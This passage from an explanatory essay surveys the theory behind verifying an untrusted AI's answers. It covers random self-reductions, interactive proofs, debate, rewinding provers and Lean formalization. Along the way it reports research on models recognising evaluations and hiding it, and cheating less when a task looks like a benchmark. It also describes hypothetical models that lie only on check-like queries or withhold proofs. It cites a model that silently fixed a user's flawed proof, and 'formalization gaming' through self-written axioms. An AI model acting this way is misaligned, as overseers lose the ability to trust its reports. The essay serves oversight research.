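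Liu and colleagues also changed one number in each problem, intending to change the answer. The same model still gave the old answer to 32% of the English problems without written reasoning and 20% with it. The old answer was still right for about a tenth of the edited problems across languages, so these figures overstate how much the model relied on memory. But the failure is worrying for a random self-reduction, which depends on the model answering the altered question rather than a familiar one that resembles it.

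None of these experiments included the strongest models of late 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The newest models that Faghih and colleagues tested were GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, both from 2025. Larger Qwen 3 models were more consistent, as were those that reasoned at length before answering, but neither size nor reasoning eliminated the changes. The strongest current models are therefore probably less sensitive to rewording, at least on questions this easy. All of these rewordings also read like something a person might ask, whereas a query about whether an odd number of fifty unrelated statements are true is much further from ordinary use.

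### Queries that look like tests

Stronger models may handle strange queries more accurately, but they are also more likely to recognise them as strange. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

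Models don't always say when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness*, a briefing from the think tank IAPS, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. For its predecessor, the figures were 72% and 11%. An overseer who reads the model's answers for signs of suspicion would miss most of the cases where it recognised a test.

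It is less clear how much recognition changes what a model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic looked for signs of test awareness in the internal workings of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge model connected such signs to a concrete choice Mythos 5.2 had made. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

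peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect directly in one artificial coding environment that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding a single line, which said that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, barely reacted, going from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls the results very tentative.

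*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) is a larger comparison of how six models at OpenAI responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect. In the added line, peralice also named what the benchmark measured, which may be why the line had an effect.

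These experiments involved agents carrying out tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about single questions. But they show that a model's behaviour can depend on the apparent purpose of an input, and a long parity question looks very much like a check. A model might answer parity questions honestly because it recognises them as checks, but lie when a user asks it something directly. The overseer would still recover the right answers through the reduction, but the model's good record on parity questions would be no evidence about its ordinary answers, or about what it does as a research agent when nobody has asked it a question.

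A model could also do the opposite, answering ordinary questions honestly and lying only on queries that look like part of a reduction. The developer would then measure a low error rate, but the recovered answers would be wrong. The domination bound would not rule this out, because it does not cover queries that were missing from training.

Multiplication modulo 101 doesn't give a model this opportunity. If the developer tested the program on uniformly random numbers, the queries 40 and 64 look no different from test inputs. To get the same protection in English, an overseer would need to combine questions so that each result, taken alone, looked like something a user might ask. Exclusive or doesn't do this, because people hardly ever ask whether exactly one of two unrelated statements is true.

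## Questions decided by human judgement

For some questions, the right answer is whatever careful people would say, such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw or whether an agent should have asked before deleting a file. An overseer can collect people's verdicts on such questions but has no formula for them. Since ordinary language offers no convenient way to combine these questions, the overseer could try to add algebraic structure by finding a polynomial that agrees with every verdict and then using the random self-reduction for polynomials.

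### A polynomial through every verdict

Such a polynomial always exists. Suppose that n yes/no facts describe each case, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and that f(b) is people's verdict on case b. Over any field, the low-degree extension of f is

f̂(x₁, …, x_n) = the sum, over all 2ⁿ cases b, of f(b) · w_b(x)

The weight w_b(x) is a product with one factor for each fact. The factor for fact i is x_i if b_i is 1 and 1 − x_i if b_i is 0. When x is itself a case, its own weight is 1 and all the others are 0, so f̂(x) equals f(x). Each variable occurs at most once in each product, so f̂ has degree at most n.

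As an example, suppose people judge whether an agent's change to a shared file was acceptable, and only two facts matter: whether the agent disclosed the change (x₁) and whether the change was risky (x₂). People accept everything except a risky change that the agent kept quiet about. The sum then simplifies to

f̂(x₁, x₂) = 1 − x₂ + x₁x₂

This is a quadratic, so three points on a random line are enough to recover any value. For the risky, undisclosed change (0, 1), working modulo 11 with r drawn at random as (7, 3), the queries are (7, 4), (3, 7) and (10, 10), and the right answers are 3, 4 and 3. The rule for quadratics gives 3 × 3 − 3 × 4 + 3 = 0, so people would reject the change. Each query on its own is equally likely to be any of the 121 points, whichever case the overseer started from.

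Every yes/no judgement about a fixed number of facts therefore has an extension with an algebraic rule and random sampling. This is a theorem that holds however people judge. The difficulty is getting answers to the queries.

### Queries that nobody can answer

The query (7, 4) doesn't describe any change to a file. It doesn't describe a partly disclosed change either, because numbers modulo 11 don't lie between 0 and 1 in any useful sense. For example, one half is 6, since 6 + 6 = 1 modulo 11. Real numbers between 0 and 1 would at least have a meaning. For example, f̂(½, ½) is ¾, the chance that people accept a change if two coin tosses settle the facts. But the real numbers, like the whole numbers, have no uniform distribution, and extrapolating along a random line would soon lead outside the range from 0 to 1.

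In the example, a random query has a 4 in 121 chance of being an actual case. With 20 facts and a field of 101 elements, only 2²⁰ of the 101²⁰ points are actual cases, or about one in 10³⁴. A developer who measured a model's error rate on actual cases would know nothing about its error rate on random queries.

Testing the model on field points would require the right answers, which are extremely hard to find. If none of a query's coordinates is 0 or 1, every weight is nonzero, so changing any single verdict changes the value of the extension. For 20 facts, the value then depends on all 1,048,576 verdicts. About two thirds of random queries over the field of 101 elements have no coordinate equal to 0 or 1, and the reduction makes 21 queries. Treating the text of a question as the input would require far more verdicts, because a question of 100 characters, at eight bits each, is one of 2⁸⁰⁰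 possible inputs.

This work is unnecessary when a short formula such as 1 − x₂ + x₁x₂ is available. But an overseer who had such a formula for people's verdicts could compute each verdict directly, without consulting the model.

### Interactive proofs and black boxes

Low-degree extensions matter to oversight because they are used to prove one of the best-known results about checking a powerful, untrusted computer. In an interactive proof, a prover exchanges messages with a weaker verifier to convince it that an answer is right. Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE, published in 1992, shows that a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponential time.

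The file example shows the main idea. Suppose the prover claims that people would accept three of the four kinds of change.

1. The verifier asks for the polynomial g(t) = f̂(t, 0) + f̂(t, 1). An honest prover sends 1 + t, and the verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 3.
2. The verifier picks a random t, say 7, for which g(7) = 8, and asks for h(s) = f̂(7, s). An honest prover sends 1 + 6s, and the verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 8.
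3. The verifier picks a random s, say 4, for which h(4) = 25, or 3 modulo 11. It then works out f̂(7, 4) independently and checks that this is 3.

A prover who claimed a false total would have to send a wrong polynomial in the first step. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so each random choice lets the prover escape detection with probability at most 1/11, or far less over a larger field. With n facts, the verifier needs n rounds instead of adding up 2ⁿ verdicts.

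The last step requires the value of f̂ at a field point. If f is a logical formula, the verifier can compute a suitable polynomial by replacing "p and q" with pq and "not p" with 1 − p. If f is human judgement, somebody would have to say how people judge the case (7, 4), even though 7 and 4 are not truth values.

Complexity theorists model such a function as an oracle, a black box that answers queries. A theorem relativizes if it stays true when every party has access to the same arbitrary oracle. In 1994 Richard Chang and colleagues proved that IP = PSPACE fails with probability one for an oracle that gives random answers, so it does not relativize. In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson showed that the proof method still works if the parties can also query a low-degree extension of the oracle, so a verifier with only the original oracle is missing the extension's answers at the field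 points.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras argue in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that developers who train a model to follow human intent cannot rely on IP = PSPACE, because they mostly have only black-box access to human judgement. In June 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team went further, writing that a result about interactive proofs "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety (quoted in Chen, Kalai and Xi, *How to Avoid Debate*, 2026). This is a rule of thumb rather than a theorem, and it may have exceptions.

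### Adding a competing prover

Debate relativizes. Like Shamir's theorem, the original debate theorem from 2018 covers all of PSPACE, but its debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater does little more work than the task requires. For a task of T steps, its work grows in proportion to T log T, and the number of human judgements stays constant.

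One version repeatedly halves the disputed part of the computation, as in a debate about parity, except that the first debater states what the computation looked like at each midpoint. The verifier checks the single step that remains. In another version, the first debater writes out the whole computation and the opponent points to one mistake. This second version uses cross-examination, the questioning of separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other.

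The judge receives an ordinary question about one step, so nobody has to evaluate a polynomial. However, the debaters, not chance, determine which question that is. If people consistently misjudge a certain kind of step, a dishonest debater can build an argument around it. The basic theorem rules this out by treating the judge's answer as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate still works if the judgement is wrong on some queries.

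They do allow for judges who disagree. In their example, a researcher wants to combine existing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. One debater excludes a study and predicts that three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If the opponent objects, human raters vote, and the first debater wins if the actual share is close enough to three quarters.

Small errors in these predictions could add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore assumes that changing every judgement's probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ, for some constant K. The number of judgements grows with K², and even with K = 1, the constants in the published protocol imply about 20 million votes on the disputed step. These constants serve to make the proof work, and a practical version would probably need far fewer votes.

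Doubly-efficient debate also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgement very accurately on any question. Chen and colleagues worry more about the assumption that one of the two debaters is truthful, which may not hold if both are copies of the same untrustworthy model. They therefore ask how much a verifier can do with a single prover.

### One prover and a polynomial oracle

A single prover isn't enough for every computation. Suppose the answer is the parity of 1,000 judgements. Changing any one of them reverses the answer, and a verifier who checks 100 at random will miss a single false one 90% of the time. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved a general theorem of this kind for random oracles: for any time bound t, there are computations of t steps that no verifier can check with a number of oracle queries that grows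 more slowly than t. This holds however long the verifier and prover interact, and even if cheating provers can make only a limited number of queries.

Chen and colleagues avoid this result by adding assumptions. In one of their two settings, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial that all parties can query at any field point. The prover runs the computation and encodes its oracle queries in a polynomial G, so that G(i) is the i-th query. A second polynomial F encodes the answers. The prover commits to both polynomials cryptographically, so that it can't change them later, and then proves that the computation gives the claimed output if F contains the right answers.

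The verifier now picks a random field element u, asks for G(u) and F(u), and makes one oracle query to check that F(u) is the oracle's value at G(u). If F contains a wrong answer, it differs from the correct polynomial, and for a million queries and an oracle of degree 20, the two can agree at no more than 20 million points. In a field with 2¹²⁸ elements, the chance of picking one of those points is below one in 10³¹.

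The saving is large, but a person could almost never answer the single query. This is less of a problem for databases, to which Chen and colleagues suggest applying the protocol. A database's entries already exist, so a computer can calculate its extension at any point by adding up a million weighted entries. With human judgement, people would first have to supply the million verdicts.

### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

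In the other setting, the verifier puts only ordinary questions to the oracle, and the assumption is about the computation. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. (If a changed answer leads to different later questions, the correct answers to those new questions don't count as changes.)

The prover runs the computation again, this time listing every question and answer, and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the list. It then proves that the computation produces the claimed output from these answers. This proof can use the algebraic methods behind ordinary interactive proofs, because the answers are taken as given and no oracle queries are needed. The verifier then picks 2/ε entries at random and asks the oracle those questions, which in oversight means asking people.

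If more than a fraction ε of the listed answers are false, the probability that the verifier finds none of them is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is always below 14%. If the fraction is ε or less, the output is still right. For ε = 5%, the verifier needs 40 judgements to achieve this bound and 280 to reduce the probability of missing every false answer to less than one in a million, ignoring the small chance that the prover breaks the cryptography. These numbers are the same whether the computation uses ten thousand judgements or a billion.

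This guarantee covers the output in the worst case, but not each judgement behind it. In a computation with 10,000 judgements and ε = 5%, the prover can answer 500 of them falsely without changing the output. If it falsifies only one, 280 random checks have less than a 3% chance of finding it. This matters if that one judgement is about whether an agent falsified its results. The overseer could make that judgement the output, but the computation would then be a single query with no tolerance for a wrong answer, and the verifier would have to ask people that same question.

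A computation may also depend on some judgements more than others. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* handles this by letting the second debater, Bob, check the more important ones more often. Suppose a claim counts as true if a majority of 99 published papers support it, and the first debater, Alice, says that 66 do. If there is no majority, at least 17 of those 66 papers do not support the claim, so Bob has a better than one in four chance of picking one of them at random. If Alice says only 50 papers support the claim, being wrong about a single paper could reverse the result. Bob can then object that the argument is too sensitive, and Alice loses.

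Alice then breaks down the statement Bob picks, and the debate continues from there. If Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a lie at each of five levels, one debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. About 4,700 debates are then enough to expose it with 99% probability, whereas checking everything would take 99⁵, or 9.5 billion, judgements. This is a worst-case guarantee for each top-level question, provided its argument can be broken down this way and the judge answers correctly.

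The paper also proves a matching lower bound. When sensitivity is at least four at each of the five levels, any checker that can only query judgement as a black box needs at least about 820 judgements to be right 90% of the time. Doing better would require some knowledge of how people reach their verdicts. The paper considers it implausible that methods like those behind IP = PSPACE could provide that knowledge, because they would essentially need to read the code of human judgement.

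### Rewinding the prover

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes the single-prover approach more efficient and removes the cryptography. It relies on an overseer who runs an AI model being able to save the model's state and restore it later. The model first fixes its list of answers in an encoded form. Each time the verifier reads part of the list, it restores the model to the moment just after the list was complete and asks for that part alone. The model has no memory of the verifier's other questions, so it can't adjust its reply to fit them. Restoring the model serves the same purpose as sending the queries of a random self-reduction in separate sessions. The method fails if the model can store information somewhere that the overseer doesn't also restore.

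Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that takes only six nonzero pixels of an image as input. The computation ran it on many random six-pixel views of the same image and reported whether most of its outputs favoured a particular digit. The number of views ranged from 256 to 2²⁶, or about 67 million.

The verifier made a median of about 76 oracle queries, with medians between 74 and 80 at each size. The probability of accepting a wrong output was below one in a trillion. At the largest size, the verifier made 840,000 times fewer queries than the computation, but the prover took about 60 times as long as running the computation directly.

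The number of queries stayed low because these computations were very robust, with a median ε between 0.30 and 0.32. The formula that sets the sample size gives 77 queries for ε = 0.31 and 2,828 for ε = 0.01. Guan and colleagues also chose their 50 images partly for robustness, requiring an ε of at least 1/8 with 256 views.

They acknowledge that the verifier didn't need a prover here, since it could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many views itself. A prover becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and the experiment did neither. The classifier was right on only 59.4% of random six-pixel views, and the protocol confirmed the classifier's majority verdict, not which digit was in the image. With human judges, it would likewise confirm what follows from their verdicts, including any mistakes they share.

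### Making judgements redundant

It isn't clear how many real oversight tasks are robust. Chen and colleagues suggest that many could be made robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people, then taking the majority answer. They leave turning this idea into a theoretical model as an open problem.

Majority voting works best when errors are independent. If people misjudge a question because of what it means, rewording it doesn't remove the error, nor does asking more people who share it. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that human judges' biases are highly correlated, both over time and between judges.

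Even if errors are independent, voting on each question separately may not make the whole computation robust. Suppose the answer is "yes" only if 100 claims are all true, and nine people vote on each claim. If everyone votes "yes", changing five votes on one claim is enough to reverse the answer, so the computation tolerates only four changes among 900 votes, which makes ε about 0.44%. Chen and colleagues' protocol would then check 450 votes, more than four per claim. Asking more people about each claim would barely help, because the answer would still depend on every claim and ε could never exceed 0.5%.

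In its agenda, AISI asks for theorems that would deal with this kind of fragility in natural language. They would be modelled on the threshold theorems of computing, which show how to build a reliable computer from unreliable parts if each part fails rarely enough. John von Neumann proved an early result of this kind in 1956. Such theorems typically assume that failures are independent or only weakly related, which is doubtful for human judgement.

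The redundancy would also have to take a form that people can judge. Many error-correcting codes spread information across parities or values of polynomials, but people struggle with long parity questions and can't answer questions at field points. A more natural form is several independent pieces of evidence for the same conclusion, like the 66 papers in Alice's argument. But if those papers all rely on the same flawed dataset, one mistake can make them all wrong. AISI lists how to tell when pieces of evidence are independent as another open question.

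## Logic formulas and formal theorems

Logic formulas avoid two problems with human verdicts, which are inexact and raise many questions that nobody can answer. The best-studied question about a formula is whether it can be true, which is called satisfiability. For example, "(p or q) and (not p or q)" is satisfiable because it is true whenever q is true. Adding "and not q" makes it unsatisfiable.

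Exact rules determine which strings are formulas, and each formula has one right answer. A program can draw a random formula of a given size by choosing its clauses (the parts joined by "and") at random, and a developer could train and test a model on these formulas. But no algebraic rule links the answers to different formulas.

Under a fixed assignment of truth values to the variables, the truth value of a formula φ is the exclusive or of the truth values of r and φ ⊕ r, for any formula r. No such rule determines whether φ is satisfiable from whether r and φ ⊕ r are. Let r be the formula "q". If φ is "p", then r and φ ⊕ r are both satisfiable. If φ is the contradiction "p and not p", then φ ⊕ r is equivalent to r, so both are again satisfiable. The answers for r and φ ⊕ r are the same in both cases, although only the first φ is satisfiable. The rule for truth values applies to one assignment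 at a time, whereas satisfiability depends on all 2ⁿ assignments to n variables.

### How a reduction would yield short proofs of unsatisfiability

Nobody has found another rule, and a theorem Feigenbaum and Fortnow published in 1993 gives a strong reason to doubt that one exists. If satisfiability had a non-adaptive random self-reduction, one that fixed all its queries before receiving any answers, then NP would be contained in coNP/poly and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level.

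NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that is quick to check. For a satisfiable formula, the proof is a setting of the variables that makes it true. Nobody knows a type of proof that is comparably short for every unsatisfiable formula. If NP were contained in coNP/poly, such proofs would exist, although checking them might require an extra "advice" string for each formula length.

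The polynomial hierarchy sorts problems by how often they alternate between "there is" and "for every", as in "Is there a move such that, for every reply, there is a winning move?" If the hierarchy collapsed to its third level, any problem with a fixed number of these alternating phrases could be restated with three. Most complexity theorists think this is very unlikely, but nobody has ruled it out, so the theorem is conditional. If P = NP, satisfiability has a trivial random self-reduction, because the recovery rule can solve the original formula directly.

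Bogdanov and Trevisan present the proof as an exchange between a prover and a verifier. Suppose, for example, that a reduction never fails and makes ten queries, each drawn from a distribution in which half the formulas are satisfiable. The prover must convince the verifier that φ is unsatisfiable.

1. The verifier generates the reduction's queries 10,000 times with fresh randomness and sends all 100,000 to the prover.
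2. The prover labels each query "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable" and attaches a satisfying assignment to every formula it labels satisfiable.
3. The verifier checks the assignments and checks that the recovery rule gives "unsatisfiable" in every run. It also requires at least 4,500 "satisfiable" labels among the 10,000 first queries, at least 4,500 among the second queries, and so on.

If φ is unsatisfiable, an honest prover passes easily, because each position has about 5,000 satisfiable queries, with a standard deviation of 50. If φ is satisfiable, correct labels would make the recovery rule give "satisfiable", so a cheating prover needs at least one false label in every run, or at least 10,000 in total. At least 1,000 of these must fall in the same position. They must all be satisfiable queries labeled "unsatisfiable", because each "satisfiable" label needs a satisfying assignment attached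 and an unsatisfiable formula has none. That position therefore has at most about 4,000 "satisfiable" labels, and the verifier rejects the proof.

The verifier has to know what share of the queries is satisfiable, which it can't easily compute. But in a random self-reduction each query has the same distribution for every φ of a given length, so the verifier only needs one number per query position, which it can get as advice. With enough runs, the chance of error becomes so small that a single set of coin tosses works for every formula of that length. These coin tosses can also be part of the advice, and the prover's message is then an ordinary written proof that φ is unsatisfiable.

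### Extending the theorem to self-correctors

This argument doesn't rule out a self-corrector, because a self-corrector's queries may depend on φ. Bogdanov and Trevisan later extended the result to any non-adaptive procedure that decides every formula using a black box that is right on most inputs. The black box may solve a different NP problem, and its inputs may come from any distribution that a program can sample efficiently. Holenstein and Künzler note that satisfiability therefore has no non-adaptive self-corrector unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

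Here the share of satisfiable queries can differ from one φ to another, so advice can't supply it. The verifier has to estimate it by making the prover label a sample of the queries honestly. To do this, it hides a query among formulas drawn from the fixed distribution. Suppose there are 10,000 of these formulas, half of them satisfiable on average, and the verifier demands satisfying assignments for at least 4,850. Almost certainly, at most 5,150 are satisfiable, so the prover can give about 300 false labels and still meet the demand. If the hidden query looks like the others, the chance that it gets a false label is about 3%.

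A query can't be hidden if the procedure sends it far more often than it occurs under the fixed distribution. Queries that are more than α times as likely under the procedure have a total probability of at most 1/α under the fixed distribution. A self-corrector has to work with any black box that is right on most inputs, including one that fails on all of these queries, so the verifier can treat them as unanswered. To identify them, the verifier needs a separate protocol, which Holenstein and Künzler later simplified.

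### What remains open in 2026

Neither theorem covers adaptive procedures. Holenstein and Künzler call the adaptive case an important open question, and some known reductions for lattice problems are adaptive.

The theorems also don't cover procedures that use the program's code. Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma found one that works if satisfiability has no fast randomised algorithm. It takes any fast program that tries to solve satisfiability and produces a distribution of formulas on which that program often errs. This can expose errors but doesn't correct them, and each program needs its own distribution. An AI developer has access to a model's code and weights, so the black-box theorems don't rule out every approach to oversight.

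The wider question is whether problems that are easy on average must also be easy in the worst case. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* that this remains open even if we assume that every problem in the polynomial hierarchy is easy on average. In 2021 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this assumption implies worst-case algorithms running in time 2^(O(n/log n)), which is faster than exponential time but much slower than polynomial time.

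Goldberg and colleagues prove that the weaker question is equivalent to one about compressing strings. The task is to decide whether a randomised program of at most s bits can print a given string of length n within t steps, where the program may also consult an oracle for a problem in the hierarchy. A coarse test only has to reject strings that no program of about that length could print even with far more time, such as t² or t¹⁰ steps. A fine test must also reject strings that such programs could print in that longer time but not in t + poly(n) steps. The coarse test is easy exactly when the hierarchy is easy on average, and the fine test exactly when the hierarchy is easy in the worst case. The weaker question is therefore whether an efficient coarse test always yields an efficient fine one. They show that no relativizing proof can establish that it does.

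Satisfiability turned out to be easier than expected in 2026. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) discussed the late-October refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that satisfiability takes exponential time even when every clause has only three parts. The refutation doesn't provide a polynomial-time algorithm, and it leaves the two barrier theorems intact because neither assumes the hypothesis.

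### Harder problems that do have reductions

A hard problem can still have a random self-reduction. The permanent has one, even though computing it is at least as hard as satisfiability. Counting a formula's satisfying assignments also has one if we broaden the problem slightly.

Consider a formula with n variables whose clauses each involve three different variables, such as "p or not q or r". For each possible clause j, let c_j be 1 if the formula contains it and 0 if not. The weight of a setting of the variables is the product of 1 − c_j over every possible clause j that the setting violates. This product is 0 if the setting violates a clause in the formula and 1 otherwise, so the sum of the weights over all settings is the number of satisfying assignments.

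This sum is a polynomial in the numbers c_j. Any three variables have eight possible clauses, and each setting violates exactly one of them, so the degree is at most the number of ways to choose three variables. For ten variables the degree is at most 120, so 121 queries along a random line recover the count for any formula. The arithmetic is modulo a prime larger than 2ⁿ, so that a nonzero count can't become zero.

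A random query might set c_j to 417, so it isn't an ordinary formula. A program could still compute its exact answer with enough time, but a model trained only to decide satisfiability could not. The overseer would need a model that was accurate on random weighted counting problems, which are at least as hard as deciding satisfiability.

Some even harder problems have self-correctors. Lu and colleagues use a PSPACE-complete problem that has one, and every problem in PSPACE reduces to it. Holenstein and Künzler write that researchers have used random self-reductions to show that certain problems complete for exponential time are as hard on average as in the worst case.

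The proof for satisfiability does not carry over to these problems because it works only when the prover can lie in just one direction. If the correct count is 50, a prover could report 49 or 51, and listing 50 satisfying assignments would not prove that there are no others.

Quadratic residues and discrete logarithms are NP problems with random self-reductions. This is consistent with Feigenbaum and Fortnow's theorem, which implies that if an NP problem has a non-adaptive random self-reduction, both its "yes" and its "no" answers have short proofs, given suitable advice. For quadratic residues modulo N, the prime factors of N provide a short proof of either answer. Bogdanov and Trevisan observe that every known worst-case to average-case reduction within NP starts from a problem whose "yes" and "no" answers both have short proofs. *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators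 from Demi-Bits* (2025) also includes among the known examples more recent reductions for problems about compressing strings, and describes black-box reductions for NP-complete problems as unlikely.

### Checking proofs instead of correcting answers

A formal theorem is a statement in a language so exact that a program can check every step of a proof. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is an NP problem, since the proof itself is the evidence for a "yes". The problem is also NP-complete because it includes satisfiability. In a sound proof system, "φ has a satisfying assignment" has a short proof exactly when φ is satisfiable. The barrier theorems therefore apply, so unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no non-adaptive self-corrector can turn a model that is right about the provability of most statements into one that is right about all of them.

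An overseer who wants to know whether a theorem is true can avoid this problem by asking for the proof. Lean, a widely used proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows from its axioms and from results it has already checked. The overseer also has to confirm that the proof adds no axioms and does not use "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step. The model's error rate then doesn't matter for safety because Lean rejects failed proofs, so the overseer needs no average-case guarantee or training distribution. A model that finds a valid proof in 1% of independent attempts has a 99% chance of finding one within about 460 attempts.

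This method has already settled open problems in mathematics. In 2026 OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. It also proved a blow-up result for the related Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and published Lean versions of both proofs. Someone who distrusts the AI system that produced the proofs can read the formal statements and run the checker.

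Checking proofs in Lean guarantees that any accepted proof is correct, but a dishonest model can still withhold the proof of a true theorem. The overseer would see only failed attempts, as if the theorem were too difficult.

Some true answers may have no short proof. Bogdanov and Trevisan cite a theorem of Eli Ben-Sasson and Avi Wigderson about random formulas with a fixed number of clauses per variable. For most unsatisfiable formulas of this kind, resolution, a standard proof method, requires proofs whose length grows exponentially in a power of the number of variables. Stronger methods may find shorter proofs, but if NP differs from coNP, every proof system requires very long proofs for some unsatisfiable formulas.

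An overseer might instead test the program's answer about one formula by asking it about others, as Blum and Kannan did for graph isomorphism. Lu and colleagues' PSPACE-complete problem has such a checker. Whether satisfiability has one is a long-standing open question, according to Holenstein and Künzler.

### From English to a formal statement

People usually ask mathematical questions in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them before Lean can check anything. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, considers this translation the main risk, rather than bugs in Lean, because the checker may verify a different theorem from the one intended. For example, "subtracting 5 from n and then adding 5 gives n" is true in ordinary arithmetic. If a translator makes n a natural number in Lean, the statement becomes false, because Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural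 numbers. A translation error can also make a statement too easy to prove. If its assumptions contradict one another, any conclusion follows.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show that a written proof and its Lean translation can differ even when the theorem is true. They asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model corrected the error without saying so and returned a valid proof, so Lean's approval gave no information about the user's argument.

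Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One estimate in the written paper bounds m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean result needs m + 5. Elsewhere, both an estimate and its proof differ. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. An overseer who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore these differences, but a mathematician who uses the paper's stronger estimate in other work is relying on something that, as far as the researchers could find, Lean has not checked.

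Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the undecidable problem of determining whether a program ever stops. No single procedure can therefore translate every possible text faithfully. Particular theorems may still be easy to translate, just as programmers can know that many programs halt.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of translation errors. Eight systems translated 227 university-level statements into Lean. A translation passed if it compiled (Lean accepted it as well formed) and two language models from different companies agreed that it was faithful. In a random audit, this test matched the majority view of human reviewers in 91.5% of cases. When the test was wrong, it had mostly rejected faithful translations.

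Their own tool-using agent produced translations that compiled for 87.2% of statements, but only 57.7% of statements also passed the test of meaning. Human reviewers examined every rejection and confirmed real errors in 23.8% of all statements, or about 27% of the translations that compiled. Most of the gain in compilation rate from using tools came from Lean compiler feedback, but nearly half of that gain came from translations that failed the test of meaning. Training or prompting a model until its output compiles is therefore a poor way to make its translations faithful.

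Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, accepted 83% of the statements translated by GPT-6 Astra and 83% of those translated by Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 21% of its own single-attempt translations. A further review found real translation errors in only four of the 54 rejections for the two newer models. That is about 0.9% of their 454 translations, not counting any errors among the accepted ones. Claude Opus 5.5 took part in this review, so it was partly judging its own work.

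Lean removes the worst-case problem from the proof, but the translation still has it, because an error rate of 1% is an average. Rewording the theorem and translating it again does not reliably fix this. Feng, Lou and Sharma (2026) note in *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* that equivalent wordings often produce different formal statements. A translator may also mistranslate every wording in the same way.

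If a trusted formal version exists, a prover can test a new translation by trying to derive each statement from the other. This test has to limit the steps the prover may use. Otherwise any two theorems pass, such as "2 + 2 = 4" and the infinity of primes, because each can be proved without using the other. Without limits, the test is also undecidable in general, because a statement is provably equivalent to "0 = 0" exactly when it is provable. With tight limits, the test rejects some faithful translations that are worded very differently. Zhang and colleagues use language models as judges, which removes the need for a trusted version but replaces the formal check with judgments that have their own average error rate.

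For a famous theorem, experts can read the formal statement and its definitions, which is usually far less work than reading the proof. Checking the formal statement is harder for questions outside mathematics, where no standard library defines the terms. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) points out that a model translating everyday reasoning into Lean has to write its own axioms, and calls exploiting this freedom "formalization gaming". A model asked to prove that an agent's results are genuine could include an axiom that every result in the agent's log is genuine. Lean would accept the proof, but the overseer would still have to find out whether the axiom was true.

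## Computer programs

Like a formal theorem, a computer program has an exact meaning, because the rules of its language determine what it does on every input. Some questions about programs concern behaviour, such as "Does this code leak data?" Others concern a value, such as the number a function returns for a given input. Questions about behaviour have much in common with questions in English, although code is far easier to reword. Questions about values are sometimes purely algebraic, and self-correction then works however the code is written.

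### Rewriting code without changing its behaviour

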